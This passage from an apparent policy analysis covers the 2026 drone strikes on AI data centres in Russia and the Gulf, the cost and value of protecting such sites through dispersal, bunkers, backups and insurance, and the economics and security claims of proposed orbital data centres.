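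The Moscow Times reports that the facilities hit in October accounted for roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure comes from the newspaper's own article of 12 October, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites and not Balakovo and St Petersburg, which Ukraine attacked later. It also counts data centres of every kind, most of which do no AI work, so the buildings hit could hold much more than 11 per cent of Russia's AI computing. The drones could have destroyed much less of that computing than the buildings held, since part of Kaluga kept working and Yandex says the supercomputers survived.

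The machines were also less powerful by world standards than some of the coverage implied. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of them, ranked 101st in the world in June 2026, and Yandex's other two, Galushkin and Lyapunov, ranked 134th and 161st, according to ServerNews. The Associated Press gives Chervonenkis's rank as 19th, which dates from 2021. Christofari Neo was 167th. All four use the A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2020 and has since replaced with faster ones. Losing its three machines would hurt Yandex badly because it has few alternatives, but Russia was far behind the leaders even with all four running.

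#### What Russia can replace

If the chips did burn, sanctions would make them hard to replace. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects Russia to struggle to find new A100s quickly. Klimarev told Reuters that Russian buyers pay high prices to import such equipment through indirect routes, and must first find a seller who is not afraid of sanctions. He doubted that Yandex could finish replacing it in a year, or perhaps at all. Kommersant's experts thought six months would be enough, but their estimate covers damaged equipment in general, most of which is easier to buy than AI chips.

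Sberbank is in talks with Chinese chipmakers. Their chips might avoid the sanctions, but Vedyakhin said in June that Nvidia's control of CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use Nvidia's hardware, was an even bigger problem than the supply of chips. A company that switches to another maker has to adapt its programs, and may get less performance from each chip until it does. Yandex would therefore need engineers' time as well as money to replace Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

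Such shortages were holding Russia back before any drone reached Yandex. On 29 September, nine days before the strike on Sasovo, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said difficulty buying modern chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China. Sberbank estimates the lag at up to nine months, while the Associated Press puts it at years. The longer estimate seems more likely, given the age of the chips and the bank's interest in making its own models look competitive.

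#### How long the delay might be

If Yandex could not use its supercomputers for six months, had no other chips to train on and made no progress, its lag behind foreign rivals would grow by six months, assuming they kept advancing at their present pace. On Sberbank's estimate, the lag would grow from nine months to fifteen, a serious setback for a company that hopes to catch up. If the lag was already three years, it would grow by a sixth.

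The actual delay may well be shorter. Forbes Russia quoted a source close to Yandex as saying that the three supercomputers do not depend on one another. Yandex can therefore install them at separate sites and restart each as soon as it has power and cooling. Its researchers can also keep working on smaller models with the remaining chips. But suitable sites may be hard to find, because Russia's AI industry was already short of electricity as well as chips, and Ukraine may find the new sites too.

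Martin's claim that the strikes "will likely still set back Russian AI efforts further" is more cautious than Klimarev's and better supported, because moving three supercomputers takes time even if nothing broke. It is not yet known whether the machines work, how many other AI chips were in the halls that burned, or whether the attack on Balakovo will delay the supercomputer planned for 2027, and the answers could change the size of the setback. Sberbank has said that its services are running, but that does not show whether the 2027 supercomputer will be delayed.

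### The attempted arson in Vilnius

On 18 October, the same day as the strike in St Petersburg, someone attempted arson in Vilnius, Lithuania. It is doubtful whether a data centre was the target. If it was, the attacks had spread to a NATO member, by a method much harder to trace than a drone. Delaney had included hiring criminals in his list of ways to sabotage a rival's AI, well below missiles.

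Until investigators establish the target, the case is weak evidence that the campaign against data centres has reached the European Union. Russia would have a plausible motive for attacking data centres in allied countries, because Ukraine keeps copies of important data there and Russia cannot bomb them without risking a war with NATO. But it would have the same motive for attacking many other buildings connected with aid to Ukraine, and the motive does not show what the arsonist meant to burn or who was behind the attempt.

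## How data centres on the ground could be protected

In an interview for Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), published on 17 October, days after drones hit three Yandex sites, Mehdi Paryavi warned that data centres are now prime targets. He urged Europe to build its AI data centres more slowly and group them in heavily guarded zones. The Emirates, where Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's sites, appear to be planning the opposite.

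### Who Paryavi is and what he proposes

Paryavi founded and runs the International Data Center Authority, which Interface's *Q&A* (2025) describes as a think tank on the digital economy, though its name suggests a regulator. Euronews calls him a UN adviser, and its French edition presented the call for a slowdown as the UN's own. Kitson, summarising the interview, names no UN body or post and attributes the proposals to Paryavi, so they are best read as one industry specialist's opinion.

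Paryavi argues that a single site can cost $25 billion and take years to build, and a war could destroy it. Builders have relied on remote locations for safety, but he thinks this is no longer enough. He suggests that future sites may have to go underground or into reinforced bunkers, or have missile defences like Israel's Iron Dome, and he accepts that this may slow the growth of AI. He also wants European countries to plan together, because shared zones would be easier to guard and would make better use of scarce energy and skilled workers.

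Distance no longer puts a building out of reach, though it still rules out some weapons and gives the defender more time to react. Ukraine has repeatedly hit targets more than a thousand miles inside Russia with long-range drones, according to the property news site Bisnow, and has smuggled short-range drones into the country to reach others.

It's less clear that Europe should respond by putting its data centres together.

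### One guarded campus or ten unguarded sites

A country with 100,000 AI chips could put them all on one guarded campus or divide them equally among ten undefended sites. If each successful attack completely disables a different site, and nobody repairs anything between attacks, the ten sites lose 10 per cent of the chips after one successful attack and 30 per cent after three.

How much capacity the campus loses depends on its layout. If all the halls draw power from one substation, a single hit there can shut down the whole campus. If each of ten halls has its own power and cooling and stands well apart from the rest, a hit on one removes 10 per cent of capacity, the same as with scattered sites.

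Guarding a site reduces the number of attacks that succeed, but not the damage that each successful attack does. The last row of the table shows the result if the campus defences stop nine attacks in ten and every attack on the other sites succeeds.

| Share of chips lost | Guarded campus, one substation | Guarded campus, ten separate halls | Ten unguarded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one successful attack | 100% | 10% | 10% |
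| After three successful attacks | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| On average, after three attempts | 27% | 3% | 30% |

A country can plan for the loss of capacity more easily with the ten sites, although the campus with one substation loses slightly less on average. The campus has a 73 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 27 per cent chance of losing everything, whereas the ten sites are sure to lose 30 per cent. If the country had 43 per cent more chips than it needs, spread across the ten sites, it could lose three sites and still do all its work. Spare chips on the campus would not help in the same way, because they would lose electricity along with the rest.

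The result also depends heavily on how good the defences are. Over three attempts, a campus with one substation does better than the ten sites only if its defences stop at least 89 per cent of attacks. If each attack consists of ten drones and one is enough to destroy the substation, the defences have to stop about 99 per cent of the drones to reach that rate. Defences that stopped 90 per cent of drones would let at least one through in about two out of three attacks.

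Guarding works better over a long campaign. After ten attempts, all the unguarded sites have been lost, whereas the guarded campus with separate halls has lost one hall on average. Paryavi's argument is therefore reasonable if the defences are very good and the halls share nothing important. If the halls share a power supply, a guarded zone is safe only as long as the defences never fail.

The country could also defend several smaller sites, though it would have to buy more defences. The Emirates are considering something similar. They had planned to build the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi complex on a single campus of 26 square kilometres. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites four anonymous sources who expect a network of sites across the country instead, possibly with air defences and some buildings underground.

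In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the site of the UAE's $30bn AI data centre, whose location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. The video gave the project's planners good reason to reconsider. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the protections under discussion include jamming drones, using blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Moving military work into mountains would also separate it from buildings that civilians use, which the laws of war encourage.

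Reuters could not establish how close the Emirates were to a final plan. G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review, which leaves room for the change. Builders started last year on the first gigawatt, a fifth of the planned capacity, so that part may well stay at the original site whatever happens to the rest.

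### The price of walls, bunkers and interceptors

Most data centre security was designed for intruders and car bombs. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists fences, cameras, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows among the usual measures. The consultancy KPMG now also regards stronger structures and compartments as essential in wartime (*Data centres on the frontline*, 2026). Compartments divide a building so that damage in one part is less likely to spread. They might have helped in the Emirates, where water from firefighting added to the damage.

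Jones gives a price for burying a data centre. The other prices below come from Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* and *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues.

| Protection | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | $5 million to $20 million, even at smaller sites | IronSite, a security company |
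| Counter-drone system | A few hundred thousand dollars to the low millions | People in the drone-defence industry |
| Perimeter walls and protection for servers | 5 to 7 per cent on top of the normal cost | Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels |
| Underground bunker | Over $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost above ground | Survival Condo, which sells bunkers |

All these estimates come from people who sell protection or have worked in the business, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that walls are affordable. The property company JLL puts the cost of land, power and buildings, without chips, at about $12 million per megawatt, or $12 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus. Another 5 to 7 per cent would be $600 million to $840 million. An owner about to fill the buildings with chips worth even more could probably afford that.

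Panels would give only limited protection. They may stop fragments or reduce the damage from a drone, but a cruise missile is much harder to protect against. Fattah and colleagues report that satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. This makes Iran's claim of a summer strike more believable, though some of the damage could date from the spring.

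#### Going underground

Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, told Jones that an underground concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. He estimated that half of that was the extra cost of building underground. If a $25 billion site needed twenty such shelters, burying them would add $2 billion, or 8 per cent, which is substantial but not necessarily enough to stop the project.

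Time and heat are bigger obstacles. Hall expects an underground data centre to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and AI companies are in a hurry. The servers' heat is harder to remove through rock, and repairs and expansion are harder too. The power lines and much of the cooling equipment usually have to come to the surface, so an attacker may be able to stop the servers without reaching them.

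Burial therefore makes most sense for a small amount of very important computing. One example is Pionen, a bunker in Stockholm run by the Swedish internet company Bahnhof. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls such places a specialised niche. Hall says most of his clients want something smaller than a city block.

#### Shooting down the drones

Data centre owners mostly cannot provide their own air defence. In the United States only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones, Forbes reports, while private companies in the Middle East have more legal freedom. Even there, a company is unlikely to run its own missile defence system like Israel's Iron Dome.

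Gulf governments already defend oil refineries and desalination plants against missiles. The analyst Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable than these sites, and that their protection depends on whether governments extend the same defences to them. But interceptors are scarce. An air-defence battery that protects a data centre may leave a power station exposed, and if the power station is knocked out, the data centre has to rely on its own generators.

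Successful air defence can also cause damage. On 4 March, debris from a drone that Emirati air defences had intercepted started a fire in the oil zone at Fujairah. An air-defence battery is also a military objective that the enemy may lawfully attack, so placing one beside a civilian data centre puts the data centre at risk. Paryavi's zones would need to be large enough to keep batteries well away from data centres.

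CEOBS cites a proposal to protect Russian data centres as evidence of their strategic value. The Russian company Yandex is keeping the locations of its new sites secret.

### Why records are easier to save than a training run

The cheapest way to protect data is to keep a copy somewhere else. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that large cloud companies would find this far more practical than burying or rebuilding their sites. Customers often keep copies within one region because moving data within a region costs less, but he recommends paying more to store them farther away.

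States have done this too. RUSI cites Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack, and Estonia, which keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy", servers in Luxembourg that Estonia controls. A land registry or tax database is small by cloud companies' standards and runs on ordinary servers, so a government that has lost its own data centre can easily rent replacement servers.

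An AI developer could also protect the progress of a training run by copying it abroad. Developers regularly save the current state of the model so that a fault doesn't force them to start again. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, the saved state might fill 16 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send abroad in a little over 20 minutes. If the developer did so every few hours, an attack would destroy only a few hours of progress.

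The hard part of resuming training is finding another site with enough chips. The EU's 2025 plans called for at least 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 in each of its largest AI sites, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, a spare set of 100,000 would cost $3 billion and might never be needed. If a developer that had been using 100,000 chips could find only 20,000 similar ones abroad, and they worked just as efficiently, the last 60 days of training would take 300 days.

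A developer could divide a training run among several sites from the start. If one of ten were lost, the other nine could go back to the last saved state and continue at about nine tenths of the speed. But the chips normally exchange results constantly during training, and slow links between distant sites can leave them idle. Exchanging results less often reduces the idle time, though it can make the training less efficient. A finished model is much easier to spread out, because a small group of chips can answer each request on its own.

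Some computing has to stay close to its users. *Special Compute Zones FAQ*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of software that looks for tiny defects on a fast production line, where a delay of a few milliseconds could mean thousands of faulty products. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, so a copy of the software in another country might be no use to the factory. European data protection law can also make it harder to move health records and other sensitive data outside the EU.

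According to RUSI, most governments do not know in enough detail which critical services depend on which data centres, so they may not discover until an attack that a hospital system, for example, had no copy abroad. A foreign copy also depends on the host country's consent and on the cloud company not being a target there too. Ukraine could store copies in safe neighbouring countries, but a country whose enemy was already attacking its neighbours would have to store them farther away.

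The large cloud companies are spreading their own risk to some extent. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that the companies would probably hedge where they locate their data centres. They have not abandoned the Gulf. Amazon, for example, plans to make up to 50 megawatts available in a Saudi AI zone by 2028. Mohammed Soliman, in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), opposes moving the region's AI work to safer places, an idea that was popular in Washington after the March strikes. A company can copy its data abroad without leaving the region, though doing so makes it easier to leave.

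### Insurance stops at war

Insurance usually does not cover the cost of rebuilding a data centre after a military attack. Tom Harper, who leads data centre work at the insurance broker Gallagher, told Forbes that almost all policies exclude war. The owner then bears the loss, along with any refunds to customers. Forbes puts the cost of Amazon's customer credits for March at about $150 million, not including repairs.

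Even cover for ordinary accidents is running short. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* puts the market's capacity at $15 billion. If that is the most insurers will cover at one site, the owner of a $25 billion site would have $10 billion of it uninsured against fire. This is consistent with Rosanes (2026), whose *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* estimates that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured.

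Putting many data centres in one zone would make this worse. An insurer can cover ten sites in ten countries on the assumption that they won't all be damaged at once, but one campaign against a shared zone could produce claims from every owner in it. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurance broker Howden, which found that war and other risks are clustering in ways that individual insurance programmes miss. Governments that want companies to build in guarded zones may have to share the losses as well as protect the sites.

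### The EU's gigafactories

Paryavi aimed this advice at the European Commission's plan for seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese computing. The Commission invited bids to build them on 30 July 2026. It is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes for €20 billion from private investors, according to the non-profit group The Good Lobby (2026). An earlier, informal call attracted 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries.

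His figure of $25 billion for one site overstates what Europe would risk at each of these. Industrial Info Resources converts the whole €30 billion into $34.7 billion, or about $5 billion per gigafactory. The programme is also already dispersed. If the seven were equal in size, the network would lose 14 per cent of its capacity with one gigafactory and 43 per cent with three. Moving them into two or three zones would increase the potential loss in each place.

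Kitson reports that the Commission has not said whether the risk of attack will affect its plans. Industrial Info Resources lists the features the Commission has promised as advanced chips, software, fast connections and energy-efficient buildings, none of which protects against drones. A bid from a town within easy reach of Russian drones might therefore compete on equal terms with one from Mora la Nova in Spain, although the Commission may still consider security when it chooses.

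The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones submission* proposes a kind of zone that would be easier to combine with dispersal. Under the proposal, EU law would require member states to set up special regions with common rules for AI data centres, energy and security. These regions are meant to help Europe triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, whereas Paryavi wants it to slow down. The zones would be spread over many countries, so no single attack could reach a large share of that capacity.

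Sabotage is a more immediate threat to the EU than missiles. European governments have blamed Russia and its proxies for suspected sabotage of data infrastructure, including undersea cables. The attempted arson in Vilnius may be part of the same campaign, although CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Fences, guards and fire-resistant walls would help against arsonists and cost far less than Iron Dome. It would be sensible to require them at every gigafactory now, and to leave enough land for air defences in case they are needed later. A general slowdown in construction is harder to justify, because the Commission can change the sites and designs without building less.

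### Pollution and the people next door

A burning data centre threatens people who live beside it, but protection plans tend to focus on servers and services. CEOBS found in October 2026 that coverage of the attacks had largely ignored pollution, and that little is known about what residents may have breathed. The world has more than 12,000 data centres, many of them near large populations. A night photograph of one of the Yandex fires shows smoke rising behind blocks of flats.

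A typical data centre holds tanks of diesel for its generators, rooms full of batteries for reserve power, and large amounts of plastic and circuit board. When lithium-ion batteries burn, they can give off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. Water from fire hoses can carry metals and other chemicals into drains and soil. Even in peacetime, battery hazards in AI data centres have prompted new research at the University of Waterloo in Canada, according to Environmental News Network's *Hidden Risks in AI Data Centres Spark New Battery Safety Research*. These hazards do not show how much harm the fires of 2026 did, which would depend on what burned, for how long and where the wind carried the smoke.

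Planners still have a reason to prefer remote sites, even though drones can reach them, because a strike there endangers fewer neighbours. Large training sites are the easiest to put in remote places, because a model in training has no users waiting for an answer. Data centres that serve banks or factories often need to be closer to them, and some, like those that Russia hit in Kyiv, share a building with offices. Their owners could at least keep less diesel on site, separate the batteries from the server halls, collect the water used to fight a fire and tell the fire brigade in advance what is inside.

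Pollution also complicates the case for dispersal. Ten sites on the edges of ten towns would limit the computing lost in any one attack, but would put the residents of all ten towns near a possible fire. A guarded zone in open country would spare them. Nobody can say how wide the empty land around it should be until investigators measure the air, soil and water after real attacks.

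## The plans for data centres in orbit and the claim that they would be safer

Several companies plan to build data centres in orbit, using satellites or groups of linked satellites that carry AI chips and run on solar power. Their main reason is the supply of electricity, not the danger of war. An orbital data centre would be beyond the reach of the drones that hit Amazon and Yandex, and no one would live close enough to breathe its smoke. But by December 2026 the companies had launched only small machines, so any claim about safety in orbit concerns equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

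### What is in orbit and what is on paper

In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a satellite about the size of a small refrigerator that carries one Nvidia H100 chip. The EU wants the equivalent of at least 100,000 such chips in each of its largest AI sites. China had launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body constellation six months earlier, and the state-backed laboratory and private company behind it hope to expand it to 2,800. Chinese state media have also announced plans for an industrial-sized "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

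Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips. They can run a small language model for only 15 minutes at a time before heat becomes a problem (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test". Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, but has not said whether a working system will follow.

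The full Suncatcher design is a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of about 650 km, all within about a kilometre of the cluster's centre. The satellites would exchange data by laser, and they would fly close together because a laser beam spreads out as it travels. At half the distance, a receiver of the same size can collect up to four times as much light, so the satellites can exchange more data.

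| Project | Planned size | Altitude | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 (Starcloud) | One test satellite | Low Earth orbit | Launched November 2025 |
| Three-Body (China) | 2,800 satellites | Low Earth orbit | First 12 launched May 2025 |
| Suncatcher (Google) | Clusters of 81 satellites | About 650 km | One prototype launched October 2026 |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Up to 1 million satellites | 500 to 1,002 km | Partly licensed November 2026; none known to be operating |
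| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 satellites | 500 to 1,800 km | Applied for a licence in March 2026 |

All of these are in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km where most satellites fly.

#### SpaceX's licence

SpaceX's Starmind is by far the largest plan. The company already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, mostly for its Starlink internet service. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites' radio links, to let it launch up to a million more. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX asked to operate them at altitudes of up to 2,000 km and to be exempt from the usual launch deadlines.

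The FCC granted part of SpaceX's application on 25 November and deferred the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the approved orbits stop at 1,002 km. SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for satellites above 600 km, a requirement that affects four of its six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Amazon's satellite company, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had all objected to the application, partly over debris and collisions. SpaceX (2026) replied that it was working with NASA on these risks.

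SpaceX got generous deadlines instead of an exemption. It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and 500,000 by 2038. EconoTimes adds a deadline of 2040 for all one million satellites, while Newsweek writes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all. Both can be right, because an operator that misses such a deadline normally loses permission for the satellites it has not launched, but does not have to build them.

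The company's own timetable is much faster. In June, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was aiming for data centres in space within two to three years. That month the company unveiled the design of its first Starmind satellite, AI1. Despite its headline, The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) describes only plans. It gives AI1 a wingspan of 70 metres, slightly more than a jumbo jet's, and 150 kilowatts of computing. Another common figure is about 120 kilowatts, which may be the average power rather than the peak. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) puts the satellites at 70 to 75 metres across.

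A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, more than the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. One AI1 satellite could run about 90 chips if each chip, with its share of the server, needs 1.3 kilowatts. SpaceX would need some 42,000 satellites to match the complex planned in Abu Dhabi.

### The economic case

AI companies can buy chips faster than they can connect them to the grid, where the wait often lasts years. Some have installed their own gas turbines, but turbine makers have backlogs too. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) doubt that these delays will stop AI from growing, because companies can pay more to generate their own power from gas, sunlight and batteries. Data centres in orbit therefore have to compete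 with off-grid data centres on the ground, as well as with those on the grid.

The advantage of orbit is steady sunlight. Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. In a sunny desert the average is nearer 250 watts after accounting for night, cloud and the angle of the Sun, so a panel in orbit can collect more than five times as much energy. To get the full benefit, a satellite has to stay out of the Earth's shadow. Google's prototype does this by circling close to the line between day and night, in an orbit that turns slowly through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. An illustration in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows AI1 in this kind of orbit.

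SpaceX also applied for orbits tilted at 30 degrees to the equator, which regularly pass through the Earth's shadow. *Space-Based Data Centers*, a study by the consultancy BCG (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), reports that in many low orbits a satellite spends about a third of its time in the dark and needs batteries to keep working.

A satellite also needs no water supply, power line or planning permission from a town council. It does need a national licence, which SpaceX got in under ten months. The company had argued that the FCC did not have to carry out an environmental review under the American law that covers major federal decisions. Approval may take longer if governments decide that a million satellites need international agreement, as the space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek they do.

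#### Launch

Elbert and colleagues estimate that launching 1 gigawatt of computing would cost roughly $30 billion at about $1,500 a kilogram, which implies a mass of 20,000 tonnes. JLL estimated that the land, power and buildings for a 1-gigawatt campus on the ground would cost $12 billion, so the launch alone would cost two and a half times as much.

The launch price would fall sharply if SpaceX could reuse Starship, its giant new rocket, as routinely as it reuses the smaller Falcon. At $250 a kilogram, launching the same gigawatt would cost $5 billion. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that solar power in orbit would then cost about the same as off-grid power on Earth does now, and that at $50 a kilogram it would be cheaper than any present source on the ground. According to Breaking Defense, Google's threshold for competing with data centres on Earth is about $200 a kilogram. Breaking Defense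 puts the current price on a Falcon 9 at $4,200 to $7,000, much higher than BCG does. BCG's figure is close to the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket.

Besides the price, SpaceX would face the problem of how many flights it needed. At BCG's ratio of mass to power, an AI1 would weigh about 2.4 tonnes, so a Starship carrying 100 tonnes could lift about 40 of them. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take about 200,000 replacements a year, or 13 to 14 launches a day.

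#### Heat, radiation and repair

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips, but in the vacuum of space a satellite can only radiate it, which takes large panels. Breaking Defense incorrectly writes that heat does not radiate in a vacuum. BCG estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs a radiator of about 400 square metres and expects large-scale cooling to take five to ten years to mature.

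Parrack and Moorhouse are more optimistic about cooling, which they find "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than on Earth. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so running a radiator at 67°C instead of 27°C cuts the area it needs by about 40 per cent, if little heat reaches it from outside. SpaceX has shown a radiator of only 110 square metres, which even BCG takes as a sign that cooling may improve faster than it had expected. The design still has to work in orbit for years, and Google's 15-minute limit shows that flight tests are at an early stage.

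Radiation damages chips as well. BCG estimates that radiation in low Earth orbit is 20 to 30 times the level on the ground and warns that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days. Shielding reduces the damage but adds mass. Google tested its chips in a proton beam before the launch, and its prototype is meant to work for a year.

Technicians can replace failed chips in a data centre on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken. A serious fault may force the operator to retire the whole satellite, including the chips that still work. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that, without chip replacement, an orbital data centre might need 38 per cent more supporting hardware, such as solar panels and cooling, over five years. BCG thinks robots that service satellites are more than ten years from routine use.

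#### How large the premium is

BCG estimates that an orbital data centre would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much in total over 20 years as one on the ground, or $660 million to $750 million per megawatt compared with $230 million to $300 million. Michael Pierce, an analyst at Technology Strategy Partners, told a webinar in April that the ratio was about five. He pointed out that buildings, power systems and cooling on Earth last a long time, while a satellite in low orbit lasts about five years.

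In Forethought's analysis, the outcome depends almost entirely on Starship. BCG's figures suggest that cheap launches would not be enough. Launch accounts for about a fifth of BCG's total cost for orbit, so even with free launches, orbital data centres would be at least twice as expensive as those on the ground. The satellites would also have to become lighter and more reliable. If launch costs fell by two thirds, satellites weighed half as much and 30 per cent of them failed, orbital data centres would cost 1.8 times as much as those on the ground. With a 10 per cent failure rate, they would cost 1.5 times as much. Only BCG's most favourable case, with very cheap launches and larger satellites of which 5 per cent fail, comes close to parity, at 1.1 times.

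Much of the cost comparison depends on failure rates, which are hard to predict for a satellite that nobody has flown. The two studies also disagree on timing. Parrack and Moorhouse think orbital data centres could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but expect them to hold no meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. BCG doubts that they will reach cost parity this decade, but expects them to win 10 to 15 per cent of the AI data centre market by 2040 from customers with special needs.

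Both expect orbital data centres mainly to run finished models, at least at first, because links between satellites are too slow for most training. The important targets for a state that wanted to stop a rival from training its next model would therefore still be on the ground. Google's tight cluster of satellites is meant to remove that limit, and if it works, the most valuable computing could move to orbit as well.

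### How far distance protects a data centre

The argument that data centres would be safer in orbit draws on the attacks of 2026. Shahed drones need air to fly, and there is almost none at an altitude of 500 km. Arsonists cannot reach satellites, and fire cannot spread between them. The computing would also be divided among many satellites. Drones hit half of Yandex's sites in four days, whereas an operator with 1,000 equal satellites would lose 1 per cent of its capacity if an enemy destroyed ten.

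The published studies make narrower claims. Parrack and Moorhouse suggest that data may be harder to steal from orbital data centres. BCG emphasises national control, because a government could process tax or health records without sending them through foreign networks, and could keep backup computing for critical systems in orbit. A state with its own satellites would gain the most control. A European ministry that rented computing capacity on Starmind would depend on a company under US jurisdiction, much as it does when it uses Amazon's cloud.

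Putting a data centre in orbit also removes some protection. Yandex could move its supercomputers to secret sites, but nobody can hide a satellite 70 metres across that follows a predictable path. Firefighters cannot save part of it, nor can engineers repair it. Its users still need antennas on the ground to reach it, and some of these may be within range of drones. States already have weapons that can disable a satellite.

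Attacking a satellite might even be politically easier than the missile strike on American soil that Wildeford and Delaney discussed. Destroying an uncrewed satellite kills nobody directly and violates no border. The American government would still treat it as an attack on American property, but its rivals might expect a milder response than they would for destroying a building in Virginia.

To be worth its cost, an orbital data centre also has to be safer than whatever else the same money could buy. At BCG's present premium, the price of one in orbit would pay for at least two of the same capacity on the ground, on different continents. If an enemy destroyed one, the other could take over all its work. Even if orbit cost only 1.5 times as much as the ground, the difference would pay for more spare capacity than the ten equal sites in the earlier example needed to survive the loss of three.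 Orbit is therefore a poor bargain as protection against drones alone, unless its price comes close to that of building on the ground or the owner has nowhere safe to build.

### Computing for Golden Dome

Speed gives armed forces a separate reason to want computers in orbit. The United States plans a missile defence shield called Golden Dome, in which satellites would spot a missile, computers would work out its path, and interceptors on the ground or in space would try to destroy it. Any delay in this process would leave commanders less time to decide.

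Suppose a satellite records 600 gigabits of raw images of a missile launch, and its radio link to the ground carries 1 gigabit a second, the low end of BCG's range for present systems. Sending all the images down would take ten minutes, and in that time a missile flying at 2 km a second would travel 1,200 km. If the satellite, or another nearby with more computing power, could find the missile in the images, it would need to send only the missile's position and course, which takes a fraction of a second. The figures are invented, and a real system would send the most urgent images first, but the reason for moving computers closer to the sensors would still be to reduce this delay.

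James O'Brien, who heads satellite communications at US Space Command, told a conference in March that he could not see Golden Dome working without computing in space, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He thought computing in space would most help satellites in higher orbits. A signal takes about 120 milliseconds to reach the ground from geosynchronous orbit, roughly 36,000 km up, compared with about 2 milliseconds from 600 km. Matt Sieber of Kymeta, which makes satellite antennas, added that China and Russia are developing hypersonic missiles that can manoeuvre. A defender has to keep recalculating the path of such a missile.

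#### What defence officials doubt

An agency can need some computing in space without needing a data centre there. Breaking Defense interviewed a dozen people in government and industry and found little solid interest in orbital data centres at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Brett Scott, a director at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said in May that it was still "very early days". A senior Space Force officer called the technology "embryonic" and said the service was waiting to see what companies could do. One industry official said only NASA had offered real support and money, for its future work on the Moon.

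Some of the doubts are technical. Some proposals call for solar arrays of up to 16 square kilometres, which would need assembly in orbit and protection from debris. An array that size could supply roughly 5 gigawatts if it turned a little over a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. SpaceX avoids the assembly problem by using many separate satellites, each of which would need only about 400 square metres of panels to generate 120 kilowatts.

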